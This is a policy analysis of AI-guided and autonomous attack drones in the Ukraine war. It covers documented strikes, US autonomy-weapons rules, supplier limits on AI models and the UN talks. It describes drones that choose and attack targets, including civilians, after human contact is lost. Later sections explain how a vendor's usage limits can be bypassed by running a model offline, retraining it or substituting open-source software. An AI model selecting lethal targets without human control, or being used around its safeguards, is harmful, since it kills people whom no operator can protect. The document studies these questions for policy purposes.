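Suppose a jammer on a tank is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and the pilot is 11 kilometres from the tank. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the tank, the jamming it receives is 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 100 metres it is almost 12,000 times as strong. Some radios resist jamming better than others, but the problem gets worse for all of them during the final approach. The video sent back to the pilot also tends to break up as the drone drops behind trees and houses.

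After the link is lost, a drone without guidance software keeps flying but cannot steer towards its target. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes in Salon a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres. At 25 metres a second (another illustrative figure), a drone covers that distance in 20 seconds, while a truck moving at 5 metres a second travels 100 metres. A drone that held its last course would miss the truck and might hit whatever was behind it on the road.

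Terminal guidance software can keep steering a drone towards its target after the link is lost. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, explains how this works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target in the video, and the software then finds the moving, high-contrast object in each new frame and steers towards it. The software doesn't identify whether the object is a tank or a bus.

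### How much the operator hands over

Software can take over more than the steering. The table separates three grades of delegation.

| Grade | What a person chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Guided finish | the object to attack | the path over the last stretch |
| Choice on arrival | the place, and perhaps the kind of object | which object to attack there |
| Free search | when to launch, and perhaps an outer boundary | where to look and what to attack |

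A person still selects the target when a drone only guides itself through the final approach, so a drone is an autonomous weapon system only if it chooses its target on arrival or searches freely for one.

Drones that steer themselves to the target in the last part of their flight are already common. CSIS reports that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025. Ukraine has introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some in thousands of drones. McAuliffe says nobody has reliable totals, but drones with AI functions seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used.

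### An apparent tank, 20 kilometres away

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the image of a target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a recent strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away. He said that without this extra guidance his unit "simply could not hit it".

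McAuliffe says outright that Mex's own link failed, which they do not. She adds that a person selected the target and the drone guided the final stage. The account of the strike comes only from one pilot, who was not certain that the target was a tank.

The evidence that drones can finish an attack in this way is better. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The drone locked onto a target and continued after losing its signal. But it is hard to tell from video how much the software did. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* called the claims about two early videos "a bit overblown", because the videos showed an autopilot holding its course after the link had weakened or broken.

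Mex's description also suggests that a guided finish is not always distinct from choice on arrival. His system has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he places the mark on a car from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car. This helps when the pilot's aim is slightly off, but if two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone hits.

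### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Most of the public evidence comes from one New York Times investigation, which other outlets have summarised.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was flying the drone. The drone and others like it had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. It was in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.

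A missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also follow a programmed route to a fixed point. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point and identifies stronger evidence in the module's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts say the memory contained terrain images for navigation and code showing that the drone had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

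This is fairly good evidence, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. According to Meduza, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

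Reports differ on what the operators chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says they directed the drone towards a specific petrol station, as do Meduza and Rzeczpospolita. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says only that they sent it towards the area. All four reports rely on the same investigation, so the agreement among three of them doesn't settle the question.

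If the operators chose the station, they had already decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, and the software only had to pick a tank on one small site. If they chose only a district, the software may have picked the station as well. Both cases are choice on arrival, but the operators left much more to the software in the second.

The drone also appears to have missed its target. It hit the wall because of a flying error, so the choice of tank doesn't fully explain who died. A human pilot who flew into the same wall would have killed the same people, and one who hit the propane might have killed more.

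### What the V2U wreckage shows

Another Russian drone, the V2U, is better documented. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, which an operator could have used to control them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication.

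The drones also contained a Jetson Orin and, reportedly, a trained version of YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in pictures. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. It therefore doesn't need satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam.

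The parts show that the later drones could not take orders after launch and had a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. They don't show how often the software chose a target or whether it chose well.

CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If software made those decisions, this was free search, and nobody had chosen the targets or even the place. But the incident happened before the June and July interceptions, when V2Us still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS treats the behaviour as autonomous but acknowledges that it inferred part of its explanation, that the drones recognise each other by painted wing markings.

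### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones about two years earlier. The information came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who had supplied the technology. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms the date.

HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that a military unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters, which flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Nobody could watch or intervene while the drones were in this mode.

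The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There is no recording of the attack, and Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test himself. On an active part of the front, a later inspection can't easily show whether one of the ten drones, another drone or a shell killed the soldiers.

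The evidence for this case is the weakest of the three because it comes from an interested party who didn't attend the event, although he had little obvious reason to invent a test that Ukraine's own rules would now forbid. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, calls it the clearest public account yet of such drones killing people in combat, "if accurate". McAuliffe notes that reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their targets independently.

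Even if the account is accurate, the test limited the software's search to an area that somebody had chosen. The software decided where to look within that area and what to attack. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the software was apparently looking for particular kinds of object, whereas the drones near Bakhmut were supposed to attack anything they found.

Ukraine has since tried a similar drone elsewhere. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been replaced as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chooses its own targets without a radio link. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those strikes.

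### Which checks were left

The table lists the controls that could still have limited each attack once contact was gone. "None reported" leaves open that one existed.

| Control | Apparent tank | Zaporizhzhia | Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last human confirmation | pilot picked the object on video | operators picked the station or the area before launch | the unit picked the area before launch |
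| Area | no separate limit reported | programmed course, with stored terrain images | a set stretch of the front |
| Target class | trained on vehicles, which helped the drone follow its target | learned objects, including propane tanks | anything the software detected |
| Time limit | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| Self-abort | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| Human veto | gone once the link failed | apparently none from launch | none once the search began |

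A drone's battery limits its flight time, but that isn't a safe limit if the drone has to attack before the battery runs out. A lease would have to end the permission to attack while the drone still had enough power to fly somewhere harmless.

The confirmation also gets older with each grade. If Mex marked his target from 500 metres away, the drone had about 20 seconds left to fly at the speed assumed earlier. The decision to attack everything near Bakhmut was already about ten minutes old when the search began. A V2U that flew 60 kilometres at a hypothetical 100 kilometres an hour would be acting on a decision 36 minutes old, which could easily be out of date.

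Limiting a drone to one kind of target protects civilians only if somebody chooses that kind with civilians in mind. In Zaporizhzhia, keeping to the programmed kind of target apparently meant attacking propane tanks at a petrol station. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes a related point about responsibility in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

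### How often do they hit the right thing?

Kirichenko (2025), a commentator writing for the US Army War College's online journal, says that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%. At those rates, an army would need 2 to 3.3 drones per hit without AI and 1.25 with it, which would be a big incentive to install the software. But he doesn't identify who measured the rates, how many flights they cover or how heavy the jamming was, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

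The Bakhmut test gives no usable rate. If a different drone hit the truck and each victim, those hits involved about three of the ten drones, and Kokhanovskyy's account doesn't cover the other seven.

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the drone attacked the right object. A drone that locks onto a school bus and strikes it counts as a hit. For choice on arrival and free search, the more important figure is how often the software mistakes a civilian object for a military one. Nobody has published this figure for the drones in these cases.

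The same recognition software would be far more dangerous in some places than in others. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles (invented figures).

| Place | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line: 5 military trucks, 5 civilian vehicles | 4.75 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Town: 5 military trucks, 500 civilian vehicles | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |

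The software is equally good in both rows. A commander who had tested it only at the front could reasonably trust it there, but could be badly wrong to trust it in the town. The area is therefore the most important control in the earlier table, provided that the drone can determine its position and few civilians enter the area after launch.

### The case for finishing on board

Soldiers have a strong argument for guidance software. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer aim, and a drone without the software may fly on unguided. A guided drone that follows a truck is less likely to hit a house farther along the road. Developers also claim that self-targeting drones can recognise objects more precisely than a remote pilot can under battlefield conditions, according to International Business Times.

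A drone with no link gives the enemy no signal to jam. According to a magazine article quoted on the blog skybrian, this is why Ukrainian engineers began working on autonomy as early as 2023. One company, The Fourth Law, now sells a module for about $50 that takes over the final approach. Modern War Institute notes that both armies also want to involve operators less in order to protect trained crews.

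Besides on-board software, armies can also use fibre-optic drones to get around jamming. These drones unroll a thin cable that carries video and commands without radio, so the pilot can change their mind until the last moment. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Russia began using them in 2024 and eventually retook most of the Ukrainian-held part of its Kursk region with their help. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that both armies turned to these drones after running into trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025.

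According to CSIS, the cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight, while guidance software adds almost none. Software is therefore not the only way to overcome jamming, but fibre-optic drones can't replace it for every target. The argument that jamming makes software necessary also supports only guidance to a target the pilot has already picked, such as a tank. It doesn't explain why software should pick a different target or search a town for one.

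### Decoys and changed scenes

An enemy can also fool image recognition. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have started to hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to hide their shape from drone cameras, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report. Soldiers can disguise military tanks in the same way, or build decoys. In a field this wastes drones, but in a town the drone may attack something else instead.

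A drone can hit the wrong object even after its operator has chosen the right target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The operator's choice of target would not have protected anyone standing there.

Developers say recognition is improving. An engineer at The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that its system can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. That may be true of the decoys it has encountered, but the enemy will build new ones, and an engineer's claim is weaker evidence than a published test. Human pilots also make mistakes, especially when they have only a few seconds of broken video. A fair test would compare the system with human pilots on the same footage, including scenes with civilians and decoys.

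### The lost chance to call it off

Even with better recognition, the pilot still couldn't stop the attack once the link was lost. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian report, says a drone pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, even from far away. This matters because soldiers may encounter only drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* opens with a Russian prisoner who saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until he surrendered. A drone in Terminator mode would have to recognise a surrender by itself, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that his drones could.

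People usually defend attack drones that can't be recalled after losing their link by pointing out that artillery shells can't be recalled either. That is a reasonable defence when a person chose the target while it was in view and the drone guides itself only for the last few seconds. It works less well when the drone searches for its own target, because the drone may attack something that wasn't there at launch, whereas a gunner fires a shell at a particular place.

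When jamming cuts the link, the pilot can also no longer call off the attack, whether or not the drone can guide itself to the target. The software could partly make up for this by aborting on its own. If the drone is guiding itself, the software could continue the attack only while the object still closely matched the one the pilot had marked, and only until a time limit expired. Otherwise the drone would turn away and crash in a place its operators had chosen as empty. This check might have stopped the Lancet before it hit the debris, but smoke or a change of light would also make the software abort some legitimate attacks.

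An enemy who learned the rule would make smoke on purpose, and an army short of drones may not want to give up so many. The check would help less in free search, because no person has marked an object for comparison. The drone would have to look for people who shouldn't be there. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a drone exploded near sheltering civilians, and people who take cover from a drone are hard for its camera to see.

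## Rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators

Reports on the attack drones in Ukraine don't mention any onboard check that would have made a drone abandon an attack. A government can require such a check before its forces buy or launch a weapon. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

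### The clause that disappeared

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version had a clause requiring engineers to design such weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and attack new targets by themselves. The 2023 version has no such clause.

Other parts of the directive now partly cover what the old clause required. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. If designers add a mode in which the weapon picks its own targets after losing the link, it becomes an autonomous weapon and normally needs approval from senior officials. That was probably also true in 2012, so the change may be small. But the new definition depends on what the designers intended. The old clause set a requirement for the design, so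 a weapon that picked a new target because of a software oversight would clearly have broken it.

The directive also requires every such weapon to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. This is the closest the current text comes to a rule for lost links, but losing the link doesn't trigger it, so a drone that is still within its limits can continue its attack.

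The directive's list of causes of failure also includes jamming and "communications degradation", as it did in 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but according to the glossary this does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging targets. The directive therefore doesn't require a weapon to fail closed, in the sense used for valves.

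### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. It needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially. This is sensible because recognition software that works well at the front can be dangerous in a town. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

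Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Some autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles, crewed or uncrewed, don't need it either, as long as they attack equipment rather than people and an operator supervises them. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

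The exemptions for defensive weapons are hard to interpret when the link fails. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails, and it counts degraded communications as a failure. Together, these definitions suggest that operators must still be able to stop a remotely controlled gun defending a base when somebody jams its radio, though the directive doesn't spell this out. The designer could run a cable to the gun or make it cease fire when it loses contact, but a base under attack by dozens of drones may need the gun most when the jamming starts.

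The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It gives wire-guided munitions as an example of the latter. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target would probably also count as a hand-guided munition.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, a requirement that would make little sense in a policy that provides for autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office dealt with the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

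The phrase still implies some practical requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, though operators can't switch them off remotely when the link is down.

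An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, argues that the phrase "humans in the loop" is misleading because it implies constant supervision, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. On this view, people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before they launch the weapon. The essay adds that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

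This interpretation fits the text, but it makes the exercise of judgment depend entirely on what the commander knows at launch. The officer in the earlier example who drew a box around a military road at noon exercised judgment in this sense, even though there was a bus in the box at twenty past twelve.

### A drone loses its link

Suppose a US unit sends an armed drone to attack missile launchers in a wood 15 kilometres away. The operator watches video from the drone, whose software can recognise launchers and steer towards one. The commander has set a boundary around the wood and a 20-minute limit. The Pentagon bought the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, so it has had no senior review.

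If jamming cuts the link before the operator selects a target, the drone is not allowed to attack, even if its software has correctly identified a launcher. The directive doesn't specify what the drone should do instead, so the designer has to choose whether it circles, returns or crashes somewhere empty. If senior officials had approved the same drone as an autonomous weapon for searching the wood, it could attack with or without the link.

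The link might also fail while the operator is selecting a target. If the operator has already marked a group of three launchers in a clearing, the drone may choose one of them to attack, because the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. But if the operator has only asked for any launcher of that model, the drone must not attack, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. This is a good rule for drones like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had apparently learned to attack types of object.

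The rule is less clear if the operator presses "confirm" and the link fails before the drone acknowledges the order. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, but does not specify whether the selection counts when the operator makes it or when the drone receives it. A designer could require a complete, signed message that names the target and has an expiry time. The drone would then refuse an order that arrived damaged or late, even if the operator had chosen properly.

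If the link fails after the drone has received the order, the directive allows the drone to finish the attack. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes terminal guidance, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. If the launcher drives out of the wood, the drone must abandon the attack because it can no longer complete it inside the boundary.

But an ambulance might pull up beside the launcher ten seconds before impact. The attack is supposed to match the commander's intentions, and the commander presumably didn't intend to hit an ambulance. The drone can enforce only the intentions that somebody has turned into limits, though, and it may have nothing on board that recognises an ambulance. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that an autonomous weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything other than the target, but this drone is semi-autonomous,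 so that review never took place.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

The 2023 text may soon be revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update, followed by yearly reviews, to keep up with advances in AI. The update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum also calls for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use.

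Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to ask how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. Nobody can correct a drone during an attack if it has no link to its operator, so testers have to find the mistakes that an operator would otherwise catch.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

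A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future. But the official's promise is stricter than the directive, so the department could change its practice without breaking its own rule.

The department is also speeding up some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a September memo that calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay too. It leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged. These measures are reasonable for a base already under drone attack, but 10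 days is a short time to examine how a new weapon behaves when jammed.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI models to the military can set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026).

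The June memorandum supports the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Next Web points out that a company could then not withdraw a model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

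The government's concern is reasonable, because a unit can't plan an operation around software that a company might switch off halfway through. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and under the rule, a company that discovers a dangerous fault must wait for official permission to withdraw the model.

A contract can't stop an attack in progress, so a supplier that wants to enforce its limits also needs a technical check. One option is to keep the model in the supplier's own cloud, where the supplier can log each request, screen it with another AI model, refuse it or close the account. Because every request has to reach that cloud, a drone can't use the model after jamming has cut its link.

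However, keeping the model in the cloud prevents only that use. The military could have the same model choose a target before launch, then send a drone with simple guidance to attack it. It could also use the model to help write the drone's software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The supplier may also fail to recognise a forbidden request, since "Mark every truck in this picture" could come from an artillery unit or a traffic survey.

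The supplier loses even this check when the model runs offline on a device such as a drone. The drone's computer runs the model on pictures from the camera and sends the output to the controls. No requests reach the supplier, so it can't examine or refuse them. It can't withdraw the model either, because no command can reach a disconnected drone. The supplier might learn of the use later from a log, if the drone comes back and the military shares the log.

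The supplier could train the model to refuse such tasks before handing it over, but a customer with a full copy could retrain it. A licence that expires unless the supplier renews it would work offline, but it might count as disabling a military system without federal approval.

Many drones don't need a model from a company that sets limits on its use. The Russian V2U drone reportedly used a version of YOLOv5, which anyone can download, and the White House wants the Pentagon to use more open-source AI. If a supplier refuses to let its model be used in a drone, the drone may therefore still be able to choose targets with another model.

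### Two more years in Geneva

International rules would apply to more armies, but governments have been discussing them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

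Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The Greek news site InfoCom reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Ukrainian site LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

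The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that the talks ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference's president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

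The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". It is, but the countries that opposed a binding mandate this time can oppose one again in 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It urged governments to act on the call for negotiations that 163 states had made in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. It also wants humans to keep control over the use of force. It contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path.

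One argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies to these weapons. Whichever weapon they use, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in a crowded market breaks the law even without a new treaty. The Pentagon's directive applies this approach by requiring a legal review of each weapon before the military buys or modifies it.

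The disagreement is mainly about whether a person can meet these duties before launch. As Anews notes, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator can reasonably judge the risk to civilians in advance if the drone attacks a marked launcher 20 seconds after losing contact, but not if it is allowed to search a district for an hour. Existing law covers both attacks but doesn't set a maximum time or area. A protocol could set those limits.

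### Must a person always choose the target?

British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

British policy may not contain such a strict requirement. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, summarising the same Financial Times report, describes the 2022 policy as requiring human involvement appropriate to the circumstances whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said it should be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary. He also said this was consistent with official policy and that Britain would keep to strict rules. The policy's wording, like the American "appropriate", is loose enough to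 support his reading of it.

An opponent's jamming is a better reason to let software finish an attack, as in Ukraine, than to let it pick the target. Carns's argument is more convincing for defence against many missiles at once, because nobody has time to approve each shot and the targets are objects in the air.

The debate has continued under a new government, which Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, say has deepened its commitment to military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's plans over human control and civilian casualties, and says the defence ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether weapons that choose their own targets hurt more civilians than those with human operators.

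### When each rule can be checked

A rule protects people during an attack only if something on the weapon can enforce it after the link to the operators has failed. The table compares the main rules on that basis.

| Rule | On the drone, without a link | Before deployment | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within an area and time (US directive) | yes, if it knows its position and the time | test it under jamming | compare the impact with the order |
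| Attack only a selected target (US directive, semi-autonomous weapons) | partly, by requiring a signed order and a close match to the marked object | test how often it switches objects | compare the order and any video with the wreckage |
| Appropriate human judgment or involvement (US and Britain) | no | review design, training and orders | question the people involved |
| No use in autonomous weapons (supplier) | no, if the customer can change the software | check the contract and the installed software | look for the model in recovered equipment |
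| No unpredictable weapons (ICRC proposal) | no | test in many different settings | look for patterns in mistakes |
| No direct targeting of people (ICRC proposal) | partly, by rejecting people as targets | inspect what the software has learned to attack | establish what it aimed at |

Most entries in the "before deployment" column assume that somebody does the work and repeats it after every update. The directive requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests, but this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three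 of ten authorised posts by February. Some of the projects were early-stage and not all were weapons, so these findings don't show that armed drones are going untested.

A drone usually destroys its log when it explodes, which makes the attack hard to check afterwards. Video sent before the link failed may show which target the operator marked, but not what happened in the last 20 seconds. The unit that launches the drone should therefore keep a copy of the order, the software version and the limits it loaded before launch. If the drone hits an ambulance, investigators could then at least check whether those limits included a rule about ambulances.
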